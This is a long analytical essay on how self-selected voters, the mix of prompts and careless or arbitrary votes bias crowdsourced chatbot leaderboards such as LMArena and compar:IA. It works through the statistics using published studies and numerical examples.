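LMArena says that anonymous battles, changing prompts and "rotating users" reduce bias and reflect diverse real-world use. Rotation keeps a fixed group from deciding the whole ranking. But if the site attracts the same kind of person every month, rotation only replaces some enthusiasts with others.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much a large self-selected sample is worth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from an exact formula for the difference between the average opinion in a sample and the average in the whole population:

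error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people disagree, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and opinion. To calculate ρ, one would give each person a 1 for taking part or a 0 for not, and a 1 for preferring model A or a 0 for preferring model B, then correlate the two lists. In a random sample, taking part is unrelated to opinion, so ρ is almost zero.

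A random sample of n people has an average squared error of about σ² / n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the effective sample size, the number of random respondents who would provide an equally accurate answer:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and 10 million of them cast one vote each. Then f is 0.01 and f / (1 − f) is 0.0101. If ρ is 0.005, then 1 / ρ² is 40,000 and the effective sample size is about 400, which means the 10 million votes are about as accurate as a random survey of 400 people.

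Even a correlation as small as 0.005 can reflect a noticeable difference in who votes. If the billion users are evenly divided, 1.05% of those who prefer A vote, compared with 0.95% of those who prefer B. A then gets 5.25 million votes and B gets 4.75 million. A's share is 52.5%, which is worth 17 rating points, although the two models are equally popular. This is an example of what Meng calls the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With so many votes, the usual 95% confidence interval would extend only 0.03 percentage points on either side of 52.5%, far short of the true figure of 50%.

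More votes from the same mix of people wouldn't help. A larger sample helps if it adds the kinds of people who were missing or covers nearly the entire population. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a survey of 99% of a population would have almost no error even if its sampling were somewhat biased. Very few large samples come close to 99%, so this can make them look safer than they are.

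The value of ρ is the weak point in applying this to arenas. Meng estimated it at 0.005 by comparing a large online survey about the 2016 American presidential election with the actual result. Trump's supporters had been slightly less likely to report their choice. Meng then applied that correlation to a hypothetical pool of polls covering 1% of eligible voters, and found that its 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

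An analyst can't calculate ρ from a sample alone, since everyone in it took part. Pollsters can check their samples against the result on election day, but arenas have no equivalent. If ρ were 0.001, the 10 million votes would be worth about 10,100 random respondents, and A's false lead would shrink to 3.5 rating points. The correlation may also differ between pairs of models. It would be close to zero for a pair that enthusiasts and everyone else judge alike, and larger for a pair on which they disagree.

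### How much tastes differ between groups

Self-selection biases a ranking only if the people who don't vote prefer different answers from those who do. Arena's votes offer some evidence on this. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) recalculated the ranking separately for each family of languages. The top five models overall were, on average, 5 to 14 places from their overall rank. Grok-4, one of the five, fell to 52nd among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

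Taste explains only part of these differences. A model may write worse Arabic than English, and rankings for smaller languages are noisier because they have fewer votes. Whatever the cause, an overall ranking dominated by English is a poor guide for someone who wants to use a chatbot in Arabic.

Language is easy to detect from a prompt, but the public log doesn't record a voter's age, ethnicity or politics, so researchers studying these have had to recruit people and ask. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the largest such project, HUMAINE, which paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. All three authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, so their employer stands to gain if AI developers stop trusting volunteers. They have published their data, so others can check the results.

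| | Arena | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Anyone who visits | People paid £9 an hour |
| Conversation | 1.3 turns on average in early data | At least three turns, with a median of six |
| Verdict | One vote | Five questions |
| Known about each person | Network address | Country, age, ethnicity and politics |
| Weight of each group | Its share of the votes | Its share of the population |

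The researchers divided participants into 22 overlapping groups, 12 in Britain and 10 in the United States. Each group covered one age range, ethnicity or political allegiance, and contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Participants chose their own topic, and each message went to two unnamed models at once. An AI model flagged low-effort messages and warned the people who sent them. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings and had to leave.

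After the conversation, participants said which model was better at the task, which communicated better, which adapted better to the conversation, which was more trustworthy and safe, and which was the overall winner. They could answer "tie" to any of these, and did so 10% of the time for the overall winner but 65% of the time for trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little reason to think about safety. For the same reason, an overall vote in an arena probably contains little information about safety.

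HUMAINE's ranking comes from an extended Bradley-Terry model. Each AI model has a general skill score, as on Arena, plus an adjustment for each group. For a particular participant, the advantage of A over B is

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

where the adjustments are the sum of those for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 stops the three from having an outsized effect together. The chances that A wins, that the participant declares a tie and that B wins are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^(−η), where a larger ν means more ties.

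This is a hierarchical model, which means it estimates all the groups together and starts by assuming they don't differ much. A few surprising votes from a small group barely move that group's adjustment, while a consistent pattern across many votes moves it further. The model can also separate overlapping influences. If young Democrats like a certain chatbot, the votes of young Republicans and older Democrats help estimate whether age or party explains it. But the model only adds up the three adjustments, so it can't represent a taste found only among young Democrats.

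The last step is post-stratification, which gives each group the weight it has in the population. The researchers averaged the adjustments for each chatbot, weighted by census shares, and added the result to its skill score. A group that made up 20% of participants but 40% of the population would get 40% of the weight.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the weighted votes of a paid panel, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It had also led the sample ranking that LMArena published from its volunteers' unweighted votes in July 2025. This agreement suggests that self-selection matters less when one model is clearly ahead.

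Below first place, the ranking depended more on who was judging. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini did better with older people, while Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, did better with younger ones. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

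Some of this movement could be noise. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in score could move them several places. But noise should also affect the ethnic and political groups, where the ranks moved only about half as far. Age probably makes a real difference, although 2.8 places may overstate it.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of countries, using Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Each participant started up to six conversations, a third of which were meant to be about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length wouldn't sway participants.

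Rankings changed with participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower in the United States, a small Llama model from Meta was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people often disagreed about the top ten, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance.

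They then applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena's data. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with Arena's voters, and some open models, such as Zephyr 7B, did significantly better. The two groups differed in who they were, what they asked and why they took part, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. But even when PRISM's participants asked identical questions, they still disagreed about which answers were best. In one cluster of identical questions, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

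Another of their experiments resembles volunteers choosing a model for everyone. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 people from one part of the sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited others. In the American sample, models chosen by groups of men tended to suit the population less well than models chosen by representative groups of the same size. Models chosen by groups of white participants suited the population slightly better on average than the representative groups' choices, but left non-white participants worse off.

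### What reweighting by age can and can't fix

If an arena knew its voters' ages, it could correct for having too many young ones. Suppose that 58% of younger people and 42% of older people prefer model A to model B, and that 80% of the site's voters are younger. A's share of the votes is

0.80 × 58% + 0.20 × 42% = 54.8%

If only 35% of the population that the ranking is meant to describe is younger, the correct figure is

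0.35 × 58% + 0.65 × 42% = 47.6%

A leads by 33 rating points among the site's voters but would trail by 17 in the population, even though everyone voted carefully and honestly and the models are the same. To correct this, the operator would count each younger person's vote as 0.35 / 0.80, or 0.44 of a vote, and each older person's as 0.65 / 0.20, or 3.25 votes.

The correction makes the result noisier, because it relies heavily on the fifth of voters who are older. With these weights, 10,000 votes give about the same precision as 4,400 unweighted votes from a sample with the right mix of ages. The extra noise would be tolerable for models with tens of thousands of votes, but more of a problem for new models.

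A more serious limit is that the calculation assumes that older voters on the site have the same tastes as other older people. They may not. A 70-year-old who spends an evening comparing unnamed chatbots may have more in common with a 25-year-old programmer than with other 70-year-olds. Suppose that 55% of the older people who vote prefer A, while the figure for all older people is still 42%. The site's raw result is then 57.4%. Weighting by age reduces it only to

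0.35 × 58% + 0.65 × 55% = 56.1%

The correct answer is still 47.6%, so the weighting has removed less than a seventh of the error. The published ranking would also now carry the words "weighted to the census", which would give a false impression of rigour.

Weighting by age can't correct for differences between voters and non-voters of the same age, which could include occupation, experience with chatbots, patience with long answers or reasons for visiting. Adding characteristics to the weights helps only if they are related to both voting and taste, and the operator has to know them for each voter as well as for the population. Meng makes the general point that weights would remove the bias if they reflected each person's true chance of taking part, but nobody knows those chances for self-selected data.

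Two surveys in India show how large the remaining error can be. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared their estimates of the share of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with the official count from May to September 2021. The larger survey, which typically had 25,000 respondents, overestimated that share by an average of 37 percentage points, even after weighting. The smaller one, with about 2,700 respondents, was off by an average of 14 points.

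Vaccination is harder to measure than chatbot preferences in one respect, because people who had access to a vaccine may also have had better access to surveys. There is no reason to expect errors of 37 points in an arena, but an error of two or three points can change the ranking of closely matched models.

HUMAINE has the same limitation in a milder form. Its weights correct for age, ethnicity and politics, but all its participants had signed up to do paid studies online, so every group lacks people who would never do so. Petrova and colleagues list education, gender and income among the characteristics they would like to add.

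### Individual tastes

Even in a perfectly representative sample, people within each group would disagree. Kirk and colleagues identified the model that Americans in their sample would choose most often. When it appeared alongside three other models picked at random, people rated it highest 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time.

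Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure this disagreement among Arena's own voters. They took an early set of Arena votes by 13,383 people and kept the 115 who had judged at least 25 battles. For each person, they calculated a personal ranking of the 20 models and compared it with the ranking based on everyone's votes, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

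Gârbacea and colleagues compared voters' personal rankings with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 when they calculated the personal rankings with the Elo procedure and 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry model. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of the voters had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

This conclusion is too strong for the amount of data. The 115 voters asked an average of 59 different questions each. With two models in each battle, that gives each of the 20 models about six battles per voter. Even if those battles were evenly matched and had no ties, a rating based on six results would have a standard error of at least 140 points. A gap of that size between two models means the higher-rated one wins 69% of the time. Even a voter with exactly average taste would therefore get a personal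 ranking with many models out of order.

Both methods used the same votes, so their disagreement also suggests that chance affects the results. The Elo procedure starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per battle, which limits the effect of a lucky result. The Bradley-Terry model has no such limit unless the analyst adds one, so a model that has won all of its few battles can get an extreme rating. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is better at picking up individual tastes, but it would also be more sensitive to chance. To distinguish taste from chance, researchers could split each person's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than they agree with the crowd.

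Their best evidence that personal tastes are real comes from a prediction test. They trained a neural network on 97 of the voters to predict a person's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their questions. On the other 18 voters, its error was 35% lower than that of predicting the average ratings for Elo, and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry. If the differences between voters were pure noise, the network shouldn't have been able to predict them. However, they chose the network design that did best on those same 18 people, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. The network may also have learned which models suit certain topics, which it could do even if everyone had the same taste.

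Most voters provide far less information than these 115, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that one person's votes may reveal little about another's preferences. A 55% win rate could come from a crowd that mostly agrees but votes erratically, or from one divided into camps with firm opinions, and it is hard to tell which with so few votes per person.

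If voters are merely erratic, the top-ranked chatbot is probably the best choice for everyone, but if they have different tastes, it is the best choice for the larger group. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer chatty ones, and voters compare three concise models and one chatty model. The chatty model loses 60% of its battles against each of the others and comes last, so someone who likes chatty answers but tries only the top three models will miss it.

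*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that when tastes differ this much, there may be no single measure of quality for a ranking to estimate. It proposes using voting theory to build rankings that represent different groups fairly. In the example, such a ranking would put the chatty model among the top three, so both camps would find a model they liked. But it would no longer order the models by how many battles they win, which is how most readers understand a leaderboard today.

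## What volunteers ask, and how the mix of questions moves the ranking

Arena voters write the prompts as well as judge the answers. One visitor asks for help with a contract and another for a limerick about a cat. These requests call for different skills, and the more common kind of request carries more weight in the ranking.

### Trick questions, greetings and short conversations

Some prompts make sense only as tests of the models. The best known is "How many r's are in strawberry?", which many chatbots used to get wrong. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and links such questions to new releases. In the week of August 8, around the time of an update to GPT-4o, the share of new prompts fell sharply, and many of the most common prompts were about strawberries. These prompts are the most direct sign of curiosity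 in the arena data, since the visitors apparently wanted to see how the latest model would handle a question whose answer they already knew.

Other people run small private benchmarks by asking the same question in one battle after another and voting each time. When Arena removed repeats by the same person on the same day, the share of unique prompts rose from 65% to 80%. Arena welcomes the habit because one person then applies the same standard to several pairs of models, but repeating a question also multiplies its influence on the ranking.

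*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) found the same habits in 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. The strawberry question appeared 205 times. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. These prompts were too rare to move the rankings much, although Jung and colleagues warn that such repetition can distort them. Each of the 53 models appeared in about 5,100 battles on average, eight of which used the strawberry question. Winning all eight instead of four would add half a rating point. The same calculation for greetings gives two or three points.

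Playful prompts include much more than tricks and greetings, but they are harder to count, and nobody has measured how many arena prompts people write for fun. When Chiang and colleagues sorted early prompts into 600 topics, the largest was wordplay and phonetics, at 1%. Poetry made up 0.8%, requests for original jokes 0.5% and role-playing games 0.4%. In November 2026, Arena (2026) filed about 16% of its text votes under creative writing. But a request for a short story could come from someone passing the time or from a professional novelist, and it's rarely possible to tell which from the prompt.

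In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that 88.7% of 137,113 decisive French votes on compar:IA followed a single message from the user. Some of these users kept chatting after they voted, but a vote cast after one message can't reflect how well a model handles a correction or remembers what the user said earlier. Bold text was also more strongly associated with winning in one-turn exchanges than in longer conversations, so voters may judge one-turn answers more by their looks.

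Arena (2025) found that around 70% of votes in its newer interface, which lets people keep chatting after they vote, were the first in their session. Adding the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so the ranking would probably change if visitors stayed longer. Something other than conversation length could also explain the shift, since the Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model.

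### The topics people bring

Arena and compar:IA categorize prompts differently, but their published figures show that they receive different mixes of questions. The table lists the five largest categories for each.

| Arena, late 2025 | Share of prompts | compar:IA, February 2026 | Share of topic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 28% | Science and technology | 17.7% |
| Writing, literature and language | 25% | Education | 14.3% |
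| Life, physical and social science | 17% | Business, economics and finance | 10.1% |
| Entertainment, sports and media | about 17% | Society and human rights | 6.9% |
| Business, management and finance | about 17% | Entertainment, travel and hobbies | 6.7% |

The Arena figures come from LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, where a prompt can belong to more than one category. Jung and colleagues grouped the prompts in their sample by a different method and put programming and AI at about 30%. They take this as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. On compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues attributed only about 7% of decisive votes to coding requests, compared with a third to explanations and 9% to writing tasks. They sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated, and about a third of the prompts fitted no category.

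*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a site of the same name that had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors can pick a suggested question, but they do so for fewer than 6% of queries. Termignon and colleagues suspect that science and education rank so high among topics because schools and universities use the site. They also argue that the data reflect spontaneous public engagement because compar:IA offers no pay, rankings or badges.

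These two points are in tension, since a pupil whose teacher has set an exercise isn't taking part spontaneously. The tension may grow because Pix, a national platform for testing digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026. If one in ten of them sent four prompts, they would send as many as the site collected in its first 16 months, and schoolwork could change the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

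### How the mix changes a result

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of casual battles but only 45% of expert ones. If 80% of the prompts are casual, A's overall win rate is

0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 45% = 57%

If only 30% are casual, it is

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 45% = 49.5%

A leads by 49 rating points on the first mix and trails by about 3 on the second. The order flips when casual prompts fall below a third of the total. Until then, moving ten percentage points of the mix from casual to expert prompts lowers A's win rate by 1.5 percentage points and its lead by roughly ten rating points. The mix matters only because A is better at one kind of prompt than the other. If A won 55% of both, changing the mix would not change the result.

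Arena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example from December 2025. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly tied, at 1,465 and 1,460. On expert prompts, Claude led by 1,545 to 1,440, a gap that corresponds to winning 65% of decisive votes. Claude would have won about 57% overall if half of all prompts had been expert prompts, but LMArena puts their actual share at 5.5%.

Easy questions can also hide differences between models. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to gaps of about 585 and 23 rating points. Thirty prompts per topic are too few to measure either gap precisely, but chance can't explain a difference that large.

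LMArena later found a milder version of this among leading models. It drew equal-sized samples from all prompts, hard prompts and expert prompts, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the top 30 models. The average gap was 56 points for all prompts, 66 for hard ones and 84 for expert ones. The first model's expected win rate against the thirtieth would rise from 58% on all prompts to 62% on expert ones.

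### How far category rankings differ today

On November 22, 2026, Arena's overall text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. A third of those votes also counted towards Arena's software ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon led both rankings, and eight models were in the top ten of both, but the rankings differed more further down.

| Model | Overall rank | Software rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 |
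| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | below 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | below 15 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 135 |

Claude Fable 5.2 came first in creative writing but was outside the top 15 for software. It trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 25 points overall but led it by 14 in Arena's creative-writing ranking of November 20. A novelist and a programmer would therefore be right to choose different models, although small leads can shrink quickly. Fable's lead over the runner-up in creative writing fell from nine points to four in two days.

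Rankings for narrower categories differ more from the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues divided the 2025 votes into 53 topics and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

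Part of this variation must be noise. An average topic has only about 70 decisive votes per model, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Jung and colleagues smoothed the figures to reduce the noise, but they ranked models by win rate, which also depends on the opponents each model faced. However, MiniMax-M1's record of 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics is too lopsided to be luck.

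### Filtering and reweighting the questions

Arena's simplest remedy is to remove duplicate prompts. In the 2024 data, 2.1% of prompts were some version of "hi", and Arena says it removes the repeats before calculating the final ranking. This is sensible, but it doesn't change the balance between topics such as poetry and programming.

Arena also ranks chatbots within categories of prompts. An AI model tags each prompt, and Arena applies the same ranking method to the tagged conversations alone. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced a ranking for difficult questions. A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and real-world use, and about a third of prompts do. The expert category, added in November 2025, is much stricter.

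Arena's help page refers to prompts by "expert contributors", but the model that tags prompts as expert uses only their text to estimate whether a specialist might have written them. A student could paste in a difficult exam question and have it tagged as expert, yet be unable to tell which answer is right.

The tags also depend on the model that assigns them. In 2025 the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" dropped, largely because Arena had switched to a more selective tagging model. A reader could easily have mistaken the drop for a change in what people were asking.

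Narrow categories have fewer votes, so their scores are less certain. In the first expert ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 1,501 points, plus or minus 26, and the runner-up was only 17 points behind. Reweighting also makes scores less certain. If an operator gave expert prompts half the total weight instead of 5.5%, a million votes would be about as precise as 210,000 unweighted ones. When LMArena tried weighting occupations equally, it used only the eight largest for this reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in that version but fourth in the expert ranking.

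*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) replaces fixed categories with a separate ranking for every prompt. Each model's Bradley-Terry strength, θ, now depends on the prompt z:

P(A beats B on z) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z)))

A language model reads the prompt and outputs a strength for every chatbot. It is trained on recorded votes so that these strengths predict which answer people will prefer. It can estimate a ranking for a question nobody has asked from patterns in votes on other questions. Such rankings are useful to someone with a particular task in mind, or to a service that sends each prompt to the most suitable model. Anyone who wants a single overall table still has to decide which prompts to average over.

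Jung and colleagues let users make that decision. Their tool displays the topics as a tree, and users choose branches, set weights and see how the ranking changes. They can also read the prompts used to calculate a score. A company building a tutoring app could exclude programming and give extra weight to history and languages. Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the tool, and Jung and colleagues report that it made the evaluation more transparent. They didn't test whether it led anyone to choose a better model.

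All these methods change the weight of the questions but keep the same voters. A law firm that looks only at legal prompts will see the preferences of whoever typed a legal question, including students and worried tenants. This matters if lawyers judge answers differently. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100,000 comparisons on Showdown, a rival ranking run by the data company Scale. They concluded that people's professions shape which models they prefer, beyond the effect of the topic.

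### In defence of playful prompts

People use chatbots for jokes, stories and idle questions, so a ranking without them would describe ordinary use less well. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a detailed critique of Arena, accepts that open-ended questions can capture uses that a model's makers didn't foresee. A fixed benchmark would struggle to do that. This is a good reason to include playful prompts, but it doesn't justify giving them whatever share a free website attracts.

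Fresh questions are also hard to memorise. Arena found that about 75% of each day's prompts in 2024 were unlike any from earlier days, and that fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. Its software counted two prompts as duplicates if their meanings were similar enough, so rewording a question usually wouldn't make it count as new. A developer can still prepare for the kinds of question that visitors tend to ask, especially since LMArena shares a fifth of its data with model providers. The advantage is weakest for famous trick questions, because a model that has learned that "strawberry" has three r's can answer correctly without being able to count letters.

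## Careless and arbitrary votes

A visitor who has asked a good question still has to read two answers before casting a useful vote. In the early data that Chiang and colleagues describe, answers averaged 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Reading both takes a minute or two, and checking the facts takes longer. But a visitor can vote without doing either and still see the models' names.

### Why voters cut corners

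In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick set out a theory of satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer to save effort. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, search their memory, form a judgement and choose the option that fits. A satisficing respondent rushes or skips some of these steps. Krosnick expected people to satisfice more when a task is difficult and when they lack the ability or have little motivation to do it.

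An arena can easily meet these conditions. Comparing two explanations of a tax rule is harder than comparing two jokes. People often ask about things they don't know, so it's hard for them to tell whether an answer is right. Nobody rewards them for reading carefully. They may satisfice even on a short visit, since *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* notes that unmotivated or unrewarded people may do so from the start of a questionnaire.

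On the other hand, arena visitors choose their own questions, and interest in a topic makes people more careful. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* reviews studies in which interested respondents gave fewer "don't know" answers and took longer over questions. In one, people who had volunteered for online panels were less likely than randomly sampled respondents to give the same answer to a series of questions, apparently because they cared more about politics. A visitor with a real problem to solve has a similar reason to read both answers. None of these studies was about arenas, so they suggest when carelessness is likely but not how common it is there.

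Arena voters who satisfice by taking the first acceptable option would favour the left-hand answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined human judgements of chatbot answers in which people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. This is evidence against a widespread habit of settling for the first answer, though people with opposite habits could also produce an even split.

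Termignon and colleagues suspect that some compar:IA users don't read both answers and judge by length, tone or formatting instead. These careless votes systematically favour models that write in a certain way.

### What random votes do to ratings

Suppose attentive voters prefer model A to model B with probability p, and a share r of all votes are random. Half of the random votes go to A, so its observed win rate is

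(1 − r) × p + r / 2

If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 64% is measured as 62.6%, and the corresponding rating gap shrinks from 100 points to 89.5. The same calculation covers random clicks on "tie" and "both are bad" if the operator counts each as half a win.

| Share of random votes | True gap of 400 points becomes | True gap of 100 points becomes | True gap of 20 points becomes | Votes before a 95% interval detects the 20-point gap |
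|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 100 | 20 | about 1,160 |
| 10% | 327 | 89.5 | 18 | about 1,430 |
| 30% | 226 | 69 | 14 | about 2,370 |

Random votes move every win rate the same fraction of the way towards 50%, so the stronger model stays ahead as long as some voters pay attention. If all the models face similar opponents, their expected order is right. The operator can make up for the lost precision by collecting more votes, but the gaps between models will still be too small, which could mislead a buyer deciding whether a better model is worth its price.

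Careless voting can change the order of two chatbots in a ranking when it is more common in some battles than in others. Suppose half of all battles between chatbots A and B involve short, simple answers, and attentive voters prefer A in 55% of them. The other half involve long technical answers, and attentive voters prefer A in 42%. If every voter is attentive, A wins 48.5% of battles overall and trails B by about 10 rating points. Now suppose 10% of the votes on simple answers and 50% of those on technical answers are random. A's win rates become 54.5% and 46%, which average 50.25%, so A leads by about 2 rating points.

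Random votes therefore have the same effect as a change in the mix of questions. If half the votes in one kind of battle are random, that kind has half the influence it would otherwise have. If difficulty leads to satisficing, as Krosnick's theory predicts, the ranking will give too little weight to the questions whose answers are hardest to judge.

The shares in this example are invented, since a vote record doesn't show who was paying attention. But there is evidence that voters distinguish between models more clearly in some battles than in others. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that results between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The paper's explanation is that people compare near-copies only on the few details that differ. Correcting for this and similar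 effects barely changed the order of the models. Differences in carelessness would probably have to be larger than these effects, or line up closely with the models' strengths and weaknesses, to change the ranking much.

### A simulation with random votes

Zhao and colleagues tested how random votes affect rankings, using a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the existing ranking as correct, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

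| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that two of the three models moved five places when 10% of votes were careless, but the moves don't follow a pattern. Mistral-7B fell five places. Llama-2-13B rose five, although it had fallen two places when 5% of votes were random. If random votes had a consistent effect on these models, a larger share of them should have moved each model further in the same direction.

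Chance is a better explanation for the changes in rank. Together, the three models appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, or fewer than about 1,900 each on average. Replacing a tenth of 1,900 votes with coin tosses typically shifts a model's win rate by half a percentage point, or three to four rating points. Neighbouring models' ratings shift too, so a model can move several places where ratings are close together.

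The ranks were already uncertain. Chiang and colleagues ranked models using 213,576 votes, almost four times as many, and their cautious confidence intervals still placed Llama-2-70B anywhere from 14th to 28th. A five-place move in a smaller sample is well within that kind of uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues could have separated noise from a lasting effect by repeating the simulation many times and averaging the ranks. The formula for random votes implies that the average order would hardly change.

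Their simulation still shows that a model with few votes can gain or lose several places in a ranking because of careless votes, even when those votes favour no particular model.

### When careful people disagree

People can also disagree after reading both answers carefully. Zhao and colleagues call a vote arbitrary when the voter tries honestly but the question gives no clear basis for choosing.

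Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates who were interested in language research, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students compared answers from four models to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" They judged each answer's thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style instead of choosing an overall winner. Zhao and colleagues expected these narrower judgements to produce more agreement than a single vote would.

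Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict. Across four pairs of models and five qualities, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.06. In an even two-way choice, a kappa of 0.06 would mean that two people agreed 53% of the time. Even for GPT-4o and the much weaker GPT-3.5, the highest kappa was 0.20, for writing style.

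Four students are too few to establish how much people in general disagree, and these questions were unusually open. Still, the result shows why disagreement can't identify careless voters. If careful voters are evenly split over two essays on education, a careful voter and someone who clicks at random will each match another voter half the time. Disagreement is informative only when most careful voters prefer the same answer. If 80% of them do, two careful voters will agree 68% of the time, while a random clicker will still agree with others 50% of the time.

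Arbitrary votes also affect the ranking differently from random ones. If two models answer a question equally well, an even split is the correct result, and Zhao and colleagues argue that operators should keep arbitrary votes for this reason. Random votes hide differences that the voters could have seen. Large numbers of arbitrary votes are a problem only when open questions take the place of those on which the models differ.

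### Why careless voters are hard to find

An operator could look at a person's whole voting record instead of single votes. Chen and colleagues found that when two models' ratings were at least 20 points apart, Arena voters chose the stronger model in 66.5% of decisive votes in 2024. Someone who clicks at random would choose it 50% of the time. A test that caught 80% of random clickers and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary voters would need about 50 such votes from each person. Even then, if one voter in ten clicked at random, more than a third of those flagged would be ordinary voters.

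Few people vote that often, since the average is only 3.7 battles per identifier. Operators also had little other information about voters at first, because anyone could use the site without registering, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, built a test of voters into the rating formula. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model gives each voter a number, θ, for how well they distinguish between models:

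P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(a − b)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of A and B. A larger θ means the voter's choices follow the overall ranking more closely. At zero the voter is equally likely to choose either model, and a negative value means they tend to favour weaker models. The software estimates the voters' θ values and the models' strengths together, so votes from people with a low θ have less effect.

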